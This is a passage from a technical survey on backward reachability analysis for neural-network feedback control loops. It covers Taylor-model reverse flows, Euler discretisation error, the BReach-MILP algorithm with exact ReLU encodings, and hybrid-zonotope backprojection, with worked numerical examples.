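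Their goal was to under-approximate the forward reachable set. A state belongs to that set if the reverse flow takes it back into the initial set, so each inequality that defines the initial set becomes a polynomial inequality with a small uncertain constant. Setting the constant to its lowest value gives an over-approximation, and setting it to its highest value gives a region that cannot touch the true set's boundary. If that region is connected, it lies entirely inside or entirely outside the true set, and checking a single point shows which.

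Chen and colleagues tested this on nine plants with two to seven variables, all without control inputs. For a two-variable jet engine model, the under-approximation was about 80% as wide as the over-approximation in the worst direction, and the run took 56 seconds. For a seven-variable biological model, it was about 25% as wide, and the run took 632 seconds. On the Rössler attractor, a chaotic system, the method worked up to time 1.5 and failed at 1.6. Goubault and Putot (2017), in *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems*, later proposed a forward method as an alternative, partly because methods based on reverse flows need extra steps such as these connectedness checks.

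Reversing time can also make the trajectories of a stable plant go to infinity in finite time. The plant dx/dt = −x³ settles toward 0, but its reverse, dx/dt = x³, starting from 1, goes to infinity at time 0.5. A backward flowpipe over a longer period is unbounded unless it is restricted to the operating domain X. That restriction is valid only if the real trajectories stay inside X between samples as well as at them.

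### The input depends on the unknown state

The network complicates backward reachability because it computes the input from the state at the start of the period, which is unknown when we work backward.

Suppose the network in the example computes u = 1 − x and the target is [1, 1.2]. The true backprojection set is [1, 1.265]. Computing the input from the state at the end of the period gives an upper end of 1.2·e^0.04, or about 1.249. Reversing the closed loop as if the controller updated continuously gives about 1.256. Both sets exclude 1.26, although a trajectory starting there ends the period at about 1.196, which is inside the target. If the target were an obstacle, both methods would wrongly prove that 1.26 is a safe starting state.

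The input therefore has to remain a free variable while the plant runs backward, and we impose u = π(x) once x is available. As of October 2026, no published method appears to apply Taylor models to the backprojection sets of neural feedback loops. We derive the following algorithm from the published parts described above, and it has no benchmark results.

1. Add u to the state with du/dt = 0. Starting from a box around the target T and all inputs in U, compute a Taylor model of the reverse flow over one period. This gives x in q(y, u) + I, where y is the state at the end of the period.
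2. Find the range of q(y, u) + I and intersect it with X. The result is a box B that contains the backreachable set.
3. Bound the network over B with linear functions, as for a linear plant, or encode it exactly with binary variables.
4. Minimise and maximise each coordinate of x, subject to y in T, u in U, x in B, x in q(y, u) + I and the constraints from step 3.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the smaller range of inputs that the network produces over the new box, if the result is too loose. Then use the box as the target for the previous period.

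The result contains every state in the backprojection set. For any such state x, let u = π(x) and let y be the state the plant reaches from x. Then y is in T, and the reverse flow from y under u leads back to x, so (x, y, u) satisfies every constraint in step 4. The argument requires the differential equation to have unique solutions and the network's outputs to stay within the control limits.

If q is linear, the optimisation in step 4 is a linear program when the network is bounded by linear functions, and a MILP when the network is encoded exactly. Shen and Chou use Taylor models with linear polynomials for speed on graphics processors. A higher-order polynomial has a smaller remainder but makes step 4 a nonlinear problem, unless piecewise-linear bounds replace its nonlinear terms.

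In the example, a linear Taylor model of the reverse flow is

x = y − 0.22u + r, with r between −0.02 and 0.046.

Step 2 gives B = [0.76, 1.47]. Substituting u = 1 − x turns the equation into 0.78x = y − 0.22 + r, so x lies in [0.97, 1.32]. On that interval the network's output lies in [−0.32, 0.03], which is much narrower than the full range [−1, 1]. Rebuilding the Taylor model for these inputs narrows the range of r to [−0.0064, 0.009], and the second pass gives [0.991, 1.268]. The true set is [1, 1.265].

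The improvement comes from narrowing the range of inputs, because the linear model omits a term that is a product of u and y. A plant with several states would also have curvature in y, so a large target would leave a large remainder however tightly the network is bounded.

### Related methods

The closest published work, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024), avoids the sampled-input problem by analysing a controller that acts continuously, so the input depends on the current state. It divides the state space into cells and replaces the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error interval. It then uses CORA to compute which cells the plant can enter next. Following these links backward from the unsafe cells gives every cell that may lead to one. The paper applies the method to an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres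 per second, with two state variables and a camera-based controller. The method needs only forward reachability computations, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

*Ensuring Safety of Nonlinear Sampled Data Systems through Reachability* (Mitchell, Chen and Oishi, 2012) computes backward sets for nonlinear plants with sampled controllers, but not for neural-network controllers. The method solves Hamilton–Jacobi equations, a type of partial differential equation, and represents the set as a region bounded by a surface. Such methods usually need a grid over the state space, so they also require much more computation as the number of variables grows.

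*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) computes backward sets first and then uses them to train a network. It linearises the plant along a planned trajectory, adds a bound on the linearisation error and computes the sets from the result. The sets describe what inputs near the plan could achieve, rather than the behaviour of an existing network.

The 2014 results suggest that tools such as Flow* and CORA are suited to backward analysis of the plant alone, although Akinwande and colleagues, whose FABRIC algorithm is the most recent backward method for nonlinear loops, describe them as not naturally suited to backward analysis. The difficulty is in connecting the reverse flow to the network. The derivation above suggests that a linear Taylor model would be enough to connect them, but it is not known whether the remainders stay small enough over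 many periods.

### What an Euler step leaves out

Some backward methods avoid the differential equation by replacing it with an Euler step, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant over the period:

x(t+1) = x(t) + Δ·f(x(t), u(t)).

FABRIC and *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) both use a step of this form with an added disturbance. Their proofs therefore apply to the Euler model, which differs from the physical system.

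In the running example, let the obstacle be [1.2, 1.4]. A start at 1.267 moves to about 1.1993 under the Euler model and misses the obstacle, but it moves to about 1.2011 under the differential equation and hits it. The exact backprojection set of the Euler model begins at 1.268, but the true one begins at 1.265, so even an otherwise exact analysis would certify some colliding starts as safe.

Taylor's theorem gives a correction. With the input held constant, the error of one Euler step in each coordinate is at most

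½Δ² · max |d²x/dt²|,

where the maximum covers the trajectory during the period. In the example, d²x/dt² = u²x, which is at most 0.117 for starts between 1 and 1.3. The true next state is therefore between 0 and 0.0024 above the Euler prediction. Allowing any disturbance in that range moves the start of the computed set down to 1.264, which covers the true set again.

FABRIC's disturbance can account for the Euler error. Akinwande and colleagues multiply the disturbance by the step length, so it would have to range over [0, 0.012] here. Their definition doesn't require the disturbance set to include the Euler error, so a proof covers the continuous plant only if someone has bounded the error and included it.

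A shorter time step reduces the discretization error but requires more steps for the same horizon. If the steps are shorter than the control period, the model must also carry the input over from one step to the next, because the network doesn't recompute it at every step. Runge–Kutta formulas, which evaluate f several times per step, are more accurate but still approximate. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) combines such approximations with safety conditions for sampled controllers and establishes "practical" safety, a weaker property than exact safety. A Taylor model of the flow needs no separate correction, because its remainder already contains the error from solving the differential equation.

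A correct one-step map still leaves out what happens between samples, a limitation that Mitchell (2016) points out for discrete-time models. Suppose the cart from the first section obeys dx/dt = u with a sampling period of 1, and the obstacle is [−0.1, 0.1]. At full speed the cart goes from −0.5 to 0.5 in one period, so it drives through the obstacle even though it is outside the obstacle at both samples.

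Taylor models can cover this case by keeping the elapsed time t as a variable between 0 and Δ in step 1 of the algorithm, instead of setting it to Δ. The optimisation then returns a set that contains every starting state from which the plant enters the obstacle at some moment during the period. For earlier periods, the algorithm uses that set as the target and sets t to Δ again.

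## Backprojection by mixed-integer programming

In 2022, Rober and colleagues published BReach-MILP, an algorithm that over-approximates backprojection sets by minimising and maximising the old state under OVERT's constraints. They knew of no earlier technique that did so efficiently over several steps for a nonlinear plant and a network with continuous outputs. Earlier backward methods either altered the network before analysing it or produced only under-approximations. Zhang and colleagues have since replaced BReach-MILP's boxes with hybrid zonotopes, which can describe sets made of several separate pieces. Akinwande and colleagues' FABRIC algorithm doesn't need known control limits and also computes under-approximations.

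### One step back

BReach-MILP follows the scheme that Rober and colleagues used earlier for linear plants. It finds a region guaranteed to contain the backprojection set, then analyses the network forward over that region. For nonlinear plants, it adds two rounds of bounding. The plant bounds allow a set of next states p̂(x, u), which always includes the true next state p(x, u).

1. Bound the plant with OVERT over the whole operating domain X and all inputs in U.
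2. Minimise and maximise each coordinate of x, subject to y in p̂(x, u), y in T, u in U and x in X. This gives a box B that contains the backreachable set.
3. Bound the plant again, this time over B and U.
4. Encode the network exactly over B, with binary variables.
5. Minimise and maximise each coordinate of x, subject to y in p̂(x, u) with the new bounds, u = π(x), y in T and x in B. This gives a box that contains the backprojection set.
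6. For each earlier time step, repeat from step 2 with the latest box as the target.

Steps 2 and 5 each require solving two MILPs per state coordinate, so a plant with two states needs eight per time step and a plant with six states needs 24. The programs in step 2 don't include the network, but they are still MILPs because the plant bounds have binary variables.

A small example shows the benefit of the second round of bounding. Let the plant be x(t+1) = x(t)² + u(t), with X = [0, 4], U = [−1, 1] and the target [2, 3]. The controller is a single neuron, π(x) = max(0, 1 − x). The true backprojection set is [√2, √3], or about [1.414, 1.732].

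Step 1 bounds x² with chords above and midpoint tangents below, on four pieces of length 1. The two bounds are 0.25 apart everywhere, and step 2 returns B = [1, 2.05]. Four equal pieces of B are each about 0.26 long, so the new bounds are 0.017 apart. Step 5 then gives [1.408, 1.734], which is 0.008 wider than the true set. With the bounds from step 1, it would have given [1.333, 1.75], which is 0.099 wider than the true set.

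Shrinking the region also simplifies the encoding of the network. Over X, the neuron's input 1 − x can be positive or negative, so the program needs a binary variable for it. Over B, the input is never positive, so the neuron always outputs 0 and needs no binary variable. OVERT bounds the plant's dynamics to an error tolerance that the user sets, so in practice a smaller region also needs fewer linear pieces.

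### Encoding the network exactly

Each neuron first computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. That is a linear equation and goes into the program unchanged. The neuron then applies the ReLU, y = max(0, z). If z lies between lo < 0 and hi > 0, and b is 0 or 1, the encoding is the one from the first section:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ hi·b,  y ≤ z − lo·(1 − b).

As before, b = 0 forces y = 0 and b = 1 forces y = z. In each case, the inequality that isn't needed holds automatically. When b = 0, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z − lo, which holds because y = 0 and z ≥ lo. When b = 1, the third becomes y ≤ hi, which holds because y = z and z ≤ hi.

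Optimisation researchers call a constant that makes an inequality harmless in this way a "big M". *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) uses the name big-M for exactly this encoding. Sidrane and colleagues use the name for looser versions and describe their own encoding, which follows the one above, as a tighter alternative. One looser version uses the same constant M, the larger of −lo and hi, in both places.

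Any sufficiently large constants give the right answer, but larger ones slow the solver down. A MILP solver first lets b take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program, and then fixes switches one by one until the relaxed answer is good enough. With b relaxed, the largest value of y at z = 0 is −lo·hi/(hi − lo), where the true value is 0. For lo = −1 and hi = 10, that is about 0.91. Replacing both −lo and hi with M = 10 raises it to 5, and the solver has to fix more switches to rule out the extra values.

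*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured the difference using a solver whose encoding BReach-MILP adopts. The solver checked whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could change a classifier's answer, and took 3.5 seconds per image on average. With a single M per neuron, it took about 4,600 seconds, mostly spent computing the neurons' ranges. When those ranges were computed over all possible images instead of the small region around the image being checked, the average was 58 seconds, not counting a one-off hour of preparation. That comparison is close to the choice between X and B here.

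A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the region needs no binary variable. In one classifier that Tjeng and colleagues tested, only about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could change sign for a typical image. They found that solving time correlated more closely with the number of ReLUs that could change sign than with the size of the network.

Even with the best possible lo and hi, some slack remains in the relaxed program when a neuron has several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations* gives the example y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed program allows 0.25. The slack doesn't change the final answer, because the solver goes on to set b to 0 or 1, but it makes the solver do more computation.

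### Why the box contains the true set

Rober and colleagues give the proof for linear plants, and the same reasoning applies to BReach-MILP. For any state x in the true backprojection set, the network outputs the control input u = π(x), and the next state y = p(x, u) lies in T.

The triple (x, u, y) satisfies every constraint in step 2, because the plant bounds hold for x in X and u in U, and the other constraints hold by assumption. So x lies in B. The triple also satisfies the constraints in step 5, because the new plant bounds are valid over B and the network encoding is exact there. Each coordinate of x therefore lies between the minimum and maximum that the solver finds, so x is in the final box.

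For earlier steps, suppose the box P̄₋ₖ contains the true set P₋ₖ. Any state in P₋ₖ₋₁ moves into P₋ₖ and therefore into P̄₋ₖ. By the argument above, with P̄₋ₖ as the target, the next box P̄₋ₖ₋₁ contains that state too.

The proof fails if the network can command inputs outside U. Take the cart from the first section, with U = [−1, 1] and the obstacle [−1, 1], and suppose the network outputs 2 when the cart is at −2.5. If the motor really applied that input, the cart would land at −0.5, inside the obstacle. But step 2 gives B = [−2, 2], and no later step looks outside B. Zhang and colleagues state the requirement explicitly and point out that two extra ReLU layers can clip any network's output to a given range. For a range from a to c, the layers compute

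w = max(0, v − a),  u = c − max(0, c − a − w),

which returns v when v is in the range and the nearer end otherwise. If the real actuator clips its commands in the same way, the extended network describes the real system and the proof applies.

For nonlinear plants, Rober and colleagues also clip the state to X, which they treat as a set of physical limits such as a vehicle's top speed.

### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid-symbolic computation

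Repeating the procedure with each new box as the next target is the concrete approach. Write f̂(x) for the next states that the plant bounds allow when the network chooses the input, and box(S) for the smallest box around a set S. Then

P̄₋ₖ = box{ x : some y in f̂(x) lies in P̄₋ₖ₊₁ }.

The symbolic approach puts all k steps into one program and computes a box only at the end:

P̄₋ₖ = box{ x₀ : x₁ in f̂(x₀), x₂ in f̂(x₁), …, xₖ in f̂(xₖ₋₁), xₖ in T }.

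The hybrid-symbolic approach, which Sidrane and colleagues introduced for forward reachability, chains n steps together and starts afresh from the box at the end of the chain:

P̄₋ₖ = box{ x₀ : x₁ in f̂(x₀), …, xₙ in f̂(xₙ₋₁), xₙ in P̄₋ₖ₊ₙ }.

Setting n = 1 gives the concrete formula and n = k the symbolic one.

The concrete approach can overestimate the backprojection set even when the plant bounds and the network introduce no error. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, with no input, and the target is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. One step back, the true set is the target rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest box around it is √2 times as wide as the target. Two steps back, the true set is the original square again, but the concrete approach rotates the larger box and draws another box around the result, which is twice as wide as the target. After eight steps,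 its box is 16 times as wide as the true set and has 256 times the area. This growth is often called the wrapping effect. The symbolic approach returns the exact square because it never treats the corners of the intermediate boxes as possible states.

The three approaches compare as follows for a horizon of k steps.

| Approach | Plant error enters | Box error carries over | Copies of network and plant in the largest program |
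|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | at every step | at every step | 1 |
| Hybrid-symbolic, n steps at a time | at every step | once every n steps | n |
| Symbolic | at every step | never | k |

All three encode the network exactly, so the controller adds no error. In a symbolic program, a trajectory can still fall anywhere between the plant bounds at each of its k steps, so accuracy over many steps depends on how tight those bounds are.

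Those bounds also depend on the concrete approach, because OVERT bounds the plant at each intermediate state over ranges taken from the concrete boxes. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues describe this as the general pattern in solvers of this kind, with a concrete pass setting the domains for the symbolic problem. Boxes that are too wide loosen the plant bounds, and some of the box error enters the symbolic result through them.

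The symbolic approach makes the program larger, because each additional step adds another copy of the network and the plant, with all their switches. For a controller with 30 ReLUs, a nine-step program can have 270 network switches, compared with 30 for a one-step program.

Sidrane and colleagues give timings for the forward case, where the programs have the same constraints but optimise the last state rather than the first. On a pendulum with a controller of two 50-neuron layers, 25 concrete steps took under 4 minutes, but the boxes were too loose to prove the safety property. Adding symbolic computations at steps 10, 20 and 25 made the proof possible and raised the time to just under 12 minutes. On the cart with a rotating mass and on the car, the symbolic computations could cover only five steps before the programs became too large, and tightened the boxes much less.

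In that work, the symbolic steps were placed by hand. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automated the placement with an algorithm that determines along the horizon when a slow symbolic computation is worth running. The algorithm reached a similar error to the paper's baseline in 20% to 70% less time.

To check only whether a given starting region is safe, we don't need to compute the final box. We can require x₀ to be in the starting region and xₖ in the obstacle, and check whether the program has a solution. If it has none, the system is safe at step k. This program is the same for forward and backward analysis, apart from the domains over which the plant bounds hold. On the largest cart benchmark, Sidrane and colleagues found that this check took less than 9 minutes, compared with more than 18 hours for the boxes. A solution may be a trajectory that exists only under the relaxed plant, but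 simulating the real system from the same start will show whether a collision happens.

### The ground robot

Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on the nonlinear robot from the first section. The robot's state is its position, and its network outputs a speed v and a heading θ once a second. The network has three hidden layers of 10 ReLUs. They trained it to imitate a hand-written velocity field that flows around an obstacle at the origin, using about a million positions with both coordinates between −6 and 6, sampled more densely near the obstacle.

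They then computed nine steps back with the concrete approach. None of the nine boxes touched the starting region to the left of the obstacle, which proves that the robot is not in the obstacle at any of the first nine steps. Forward analysis would have been difficult here for the same reason as in the linear case. They did not report a running time.

This plant is an unusual test of the algorithm because it is nonlinear only in its inputs. Step 3 shrinks the range of the position but still allows any input in U, so the bounds on v·cos θ and v·sin θ have the same domain as before. The smaller region can improve only the network encoding. Restricting the inputs to the range of speeds and headings that the network produces over B would tighten the plant bounds too.

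In the linear version of the robot, where the network outputs the two velocity components, every set stayed close to the obstacle. In the nonlinear version, each set unexpectedly lay further to the right than the one before, which means some robots to the right of the obstacle turn back and drive into it. Simulating samples from the first set confirmed this.

The cause is that the team represented the heading as a number from 0 to 2π, where both ends mean "right". To the right of the obstacle, the velocity field points almost exactly right. Its heading is about 0.07 at (3, 0.1), just above the horizontal axis, and about 6.22 at (3, −0.1), just below it. These directions are nearly the same, but the numbers are far apart. A ReLU network is a continuous function, so a network that reproduces both values must output every heading in between, including π, which points left, somewhere on the segment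 joining the two points.

A robot on that line just to the right of the obstacle drives into it in one step. A robot about one step length further right can drive to where the first one started, and so on, which is why the sets move to the right.

A simplified model shows roughly how hard it would be to find such starts by testing. Suppose the speed is 1 and the heading falls linearly from 2π to 0 across a strip that extends 0.1 to each side of the axis. A robot a small distance s from the axis has a heading slightly off π, which carries it to about 32s from the axis in one step. The band of starts that stay near the axis for k steps therefore becomes about 32 times thinner with each extra step. Random simulations would almost never hit this band when k is more than a few, but the solver has to account for every state that satisfies the constraints, however thin the band is.

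The proof of safety is still correct, since the robot starts on the left, but it depends on where the heading's numerical value jumps. If the heading ran from −π to π instead, the jump would occur wherever the velocity field points left. On the horizontal axis, that is the stretch from −2 to 0, which begins just in front of the obstacle. There the network's output would have to pass through a heading of 0, which would drive the robot right, into the obstacle. Rober and colleagues conclude that the backprojection sets would then extend left to the starting region and the system would be unsafe.

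They also used the robot to compare the concrete and hybrid-symbolic approaches, with an arbitrary target and a symbolic step after every third concrete one. To estimate the true sets, they simulated 50,000 random starts and kept those that reached the target. The symbolic boxes were visibly tighter than the concrete ones, although the comparison is only a plot, with no numerical error values. Both kinds became looser further back in time, partly because error builds up over the concrete steps and partly because the true sets become less and less rectangular, so even the smallest box around them contains a lot of empty space.

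### Limits

The exact encoding works only for networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU, whereas the linear-plant algorithms also accept smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. OVERT could bound a tanh in the same way as it bounds a sine in the plant, and Sidrane and colleagues tried this in a forward analysis of a pendulum with a single layer of 25 neurons. The computed sets were close to the simulated ones, but they did not expect the approach to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks. Bounding the activations also introduces error into the controller encoding.

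Longer symbolic chains stop over-approximation error from carrying over from one step to the next, but the algorithm still outputs one box per step, so the error from the box shape remains. For linear plants, Rober and colleagues reduce this error by splitting the backreachable box and analysing the parts separately, but the published BReach-MILP does not include this step.

Rober and colleagues did not report a test of BReach-MILP on more than two state variables. Their six-state quadrotor test used a linearised plant and the linear-programming algorithm, which took 28 seconds. The number of MILPs grows only in proportion to the number of states, but each one may take longer to solve, because plants with more states usually have more curves to bound and larger controllers. Step 1 also has to bound the plant over the whole operating domain X. With more states, and products between them, these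 first bounds can be loose. Loose bounds make B large, which loosens the second set of plant bounds and widens the neuron ranges.

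## Backprojection with hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and colleagues represent each backprojection set as a hybrid zonotope rather than a box, as BReach-MILP does. The hybrid zonotope stores the constraints themselves, and their method uses the whole set as the target for the next step back.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of vectors called generators. Its points are the centre plus any linear combination of the generators with multipliers between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators give a parallelogram and three usually give a hexagon. Zonotopes are symmetric about the centre. Constrained zonotopes also require the multipliers to satisfy linear equations, so they need not be symmetric and can describe any polytope.

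Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, added a second list of generators whose multipliers can only be −1 or 1:

Z = { c + Gᶜξ + Gᵇs : Aᶜξ + Aᵇs = d, each entry of ξ in [−1, 1], each entry of s equal to −1 or 1 }.

The columns of Gᶜ are the continuous generators and the columns of Gᵇ are the binary generators. The squaring map from the first section gives a small example. The two intervals in its backprojection set, [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1], together are the hybrid zonotope

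{ 0.1ξ + s : ξ in [−1, 1], s = −1 or 1 }.

The value of s determines the interval, and ξ determines the point inside it. If s could take any value between −1 and 1, the same formula would give [−1.1, 1.1], a single box that also covers the empty middle.

Fixing the binary variables s turns a hybrid zonotope into a constrained zonotope, because Gᵇs then only moves the centre and Aᵇs only changes the right-hand side of the equations. Since n binary variables have 2ⁿ possible settings, the set can have up to 2ⁿ pieces. For example, 0.1ξ + s₁ + 3s₂ describes four intervals, centred at −4, −2, 2 and 4. Each further binary generator can double the number of pieces.

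Pieces from different settings of the binary multipliers may overlap, and some settings may give no piece. In one example by Bird and colleagues, three continuous and three binary multipliers must add up to 1. If all three binary multipliers are −1, the continuous ones must add up to 4, but their sum can't exceed 3, so only seven of the eight settings give a piece.

Any finite union of polytopes is a hybrid zonotope, although combining polytopes one at a time makes the description longer. Listing the pieces of a hybrid zonotope can mean trying all 2ⁿ settings of its n binary variables, so Bird and colleagues recommend the format mainly for calculations that don't need the list. Checking whether the set is empty, or whether it touches another set, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP).

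The pieces of a hybrid zonotope always have flat sides, so the backprojection set of a nonlinear plant usually has to be approximated. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) proposes a version with curved sides to represent the exact reachable sets of some switching nonlinear systems.

### Matching the network, the plant and the target

The graph set of a function is the set of all its input–output pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe three sets as hybrid zonotopes:

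- the pairs (x, u) with x in X and u = π(x)
- a set of triples (x, u, y) that contains every triple with y = p(x, u)
- the target T, which contains the allowed values of y.

A state x belongs to the computed set if there are u and y such that (x, u) is in the network's set, (x, u, y) is in the plant's set, and y is in the target.

The ReLU has a simple graph set of two line segments. If its input z ranges from lo < 0 to hi > 0, Zhang and colleagues describe the graph of y = max(0, z) with four continuous multipliers and one binary multiplier:

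z = (lo/2)(ξ₁ + s) + (hi/2)(1 − ξ₂),  y = (hi/2)(1 − ξ₂),

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1,  ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1.

Setting s = 1 forces ξ₂ = 1, so y = 0 and z runs from lo to 0. Setting s = −1 forces ξ₁ = 1, so y = z and both run from 0 to hi. The multipliers ξ₃ and ξ₄ only turn inequalities into equations. To describe a whole network, the algorithm works layer by layer, multiplying by the weights and adding these equations for each neuron, so the description grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

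The algorithm then matches the sets. Each set has its own multipliers, so there are two expressions for x and u, one from the network and one from the plant. The algorithm adds equations that make them equal, and does the same for the two expressions for y. With n states and m inputs, this adds 2n + m equations. The resulting set is the network's expression for x, subject to all the old and new equations. The method's main theorem gives this set in closed form. The matrices of the resulting set are the old matrices stacked together, and writing them down takes no optimisation.

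The first section's controller π(x) = 2·max(0, −x) shows the matching at work. Together with the plant x + u, it sends x to |x|. Take X = [−2, 2] and the target [0.9, 1.1]. The ReLU's input is −x, so lo = −2 and hi = 2, and the formulas above give

x = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + s − 1,  u = 2(1 − ξ₂).

The target is y = 1 + 0.1ξ₅. Setting x + u equal to y leaves one new equation,

ξ₁ − ξ₂ + s = 0.1ξ₅.

If s = 1, then ξ₂ = 1 and x = 1 + 0.1ξ₅, which gives [0.9, 1.1]. If s = −1, then ξ₁ = 1 and x = −1 − 0.1ξ₅, which gives [−1.1, −0.9]. The resulting set contains both intervals and nothing between them.

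This example is exact because the plant is linear, so its formula can go straight into the equations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) proves that the method is exact for every linear plant with a ReLU controller.

For nonlinear plants, the set of triples must be larger than the plant's true graph. The computed backprojection set still contains the true one, by the same argument as for BReach-MILP. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the formula returns only states for which some u and y satisfy all three descriptions. With a ReLU controller, every excess state therefore comes from the bounds on the plant. As with BReach-MILP, the theorem assumes that the network's outputs stay within the control limits.

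When the plant has the form p(x, u) = g(x) + Bu, so that the input enters linearly, only g needs bounds, and the result has m fewer matching equations.

### Several steps back

The second step uses the set computed in the first step, with all its pieces, as its target. This is a symbolic computation in the sense of the previous section, so no error from box approximation carries over between steps, and each step adds a copy of the network and the plant bounds to the computation.

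The representation grows linearly with the number of steps, but the time to analyse it can grow much faster. The linear-plant paper tests a network with 12 ReLUs that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum, with no separate controller. Constructing the sets for 50 steps took 0.891 seconds. The five-step set has 60 binary variables, which allow about 10¹⁸ settings, but only 31 settings give a non-empty polytope. The 50-step set has 600 binary variables.

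Zhang and colleagues compared this with RPM, an algorithm that works out which ReLUs are active in each region and that produced the same sets in 69.8 seconds. The comparison favours hybrid zonotopes because their time of 0.891 seconds covers only constructing the matrices. Checking safety with the sets requires solving one MILP per step, and finding the 31 polytopes requires a search. *pyspect* (2025), which describes a toolbox that can use hybrid zonotopes, also warns that their growth may make later computations more demanding.

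### Refining the plant bounds

The triples (x, u, y) only have to cover the plant where the loop can actually reach the target. Bounds over all of X and U are valid but loose, so Zhang and colleagues recompute them:

1. Bound the plant over X and U, and compute the sets for steps 1 to T.
2. For each step, take the pairs (x, π(x)) with x in the computed set and find the range of every coordinate in which the plant is nonlinear. Each range takes two MILPs.
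3. Bound the plant again over these ranges, with a separate bound for each step, and recompute all the sets, starting from the target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of passes.

The true backprojection set lies inside each computed set, so the smaller ranges still contain every state and input that matters.

The ranges include only inputs that the network can produce near the target, whereas BReach-MILP's second round of bounds allows every input in U. However, BReach-MILP encodes the network over the smaller region, which can remove binary variables. Zhang and colleagues compute the network's graph set once, over all of X, with one pair of large constants as the input range for every neuron. Refinement tightens the sets but does not change the number of binary variables.

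Refinement can also stall when the set is disconnected. An example is again the squaring map, with X = [−2, 2] and the target [0.81, 1.21], where chords and midpoint tangents bound x² on four equal subintervals of X. The true set has a total length of 0.4.

| Bounds on x² cover | Computed set | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | ±[0.810, 1.153] | 0.687 |
| [−1.153, 1.153], after one pass | ±[0.853, 1.132] | 0.559 |
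| [−1.132, 1.132], after two passes | ±[0.854, 1.132] | 0.555 |

The second pass achieves almost nothing because step 2 finds a single range for x that includes the empty middle. Two of the four pieces therefore bound the curve where no state leads to the target. The published algorithm does not give each interval its own range after the first computation. Doing so, with two pieces on each interval, would reduce the total length to about 0.41 without extra pieces.

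### Special ordered sets and OVERT

Any method that encloses a curve between straight segments can produce the plant's set of triples. Zhang and colleagues use special ordered sets and OVERT.

A special ordered set approximation samples the curve at N breakpoints and joins neighbouring points with straight segments. Binary variables select one segment at a time. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (Siefert, Bird and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sin x on [−4, 4], with 21 breakpoints and 20 segments. Each segment is 0.4 wide in x, so by the formula M h²/8 from the second section it is at most 0.02 from the curve. The method then widens every segment by the largest error on the domain, as the second section described for x³.

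For functions of several variables, Siefert and colleagues split the formula into parts with one or two arguments. Their pendulum model needs a sine, a cosine and one product. Linear combinations need no further approximation because linear maps of hybrid zonotopes are also hybrid zonotopes. They can represent a product of two variables as a single surface made of triangles, whereas OVERT rewrites it with logarithms and an exponential.

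In their simplified version of OVERT, Zhang and colleagues optimise the shared breakpoints for only one of the two bounds. For one curve with N breakpoints, the two hybrid zonotopes have these sizes:

| | Special ordered set | OVERT | Special ordered set, N = 10 | OVERT, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous generators | 2N + 2 | 4N − 4 | 22 | 36 |
| Binary generators | N − 1 | N − 1 | 9 | 9 |
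| Equations | N + 4 | 2N | 14 | 20 |

OVERT needs more generators and equations but the same number of binary variables, so the solver has no more combinations of binary values to search.

OVERT is usually tighter because the gap between its bounds varies along the curve, while the special ordered set applies its worst error everywhere. For x³ on [−2, 1.1] with 10 evenly spaced breakpoints, the special ordered set's bounds enclose an area of about 1.10, while chords and midpoint tangents on the same pieces enclose about 0.23. The simplified OVERT bounds would be somewhat looser than the chords and tangents, because the upper and lower bounds must both meet the curve at the ends of the domain.

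### The Duffing oscillator

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a vibrating system with a cubic force. Its state consists of a position x₁ and a velocity x₂, and in discrete time the plant is

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + 0.3x₂(t),

x₂(t+1) = 0.3x₁(t) + 0.82x₂(t) − 0.3x₁(t)³ + 0.3u(t).

The operating domain is [−2, 1.1] × [−2, 3], the input lies in [0, 5], and the target is the square [0.95, 1.05] × [0.95, 1.05]. The controller is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, which the team trained to copy a controller from earlier work on the same system. They bounded the cubic term with 10 breakpoints and estimated the true sets by simulating a grid of starting states.

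The computed sets contained all the sampled states, as the theorem requires. Refinement made the sets much tighter, and OVERT gave tighter sets than special ordered sets did. The numbers of generators and equations grew linearly over the eight steps. With 15 neurons and 9 segments for the cubic term, each step adds 24 binary variables, or 192 over eight steps, if the network needs no extra neurons to clip its output.

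The team measured error as the fraction of the computed five-step set's volume that does not lead to the target. The error stopped falling after one refinement pass, while each further pass added about the same amount of time. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate the errors or times.

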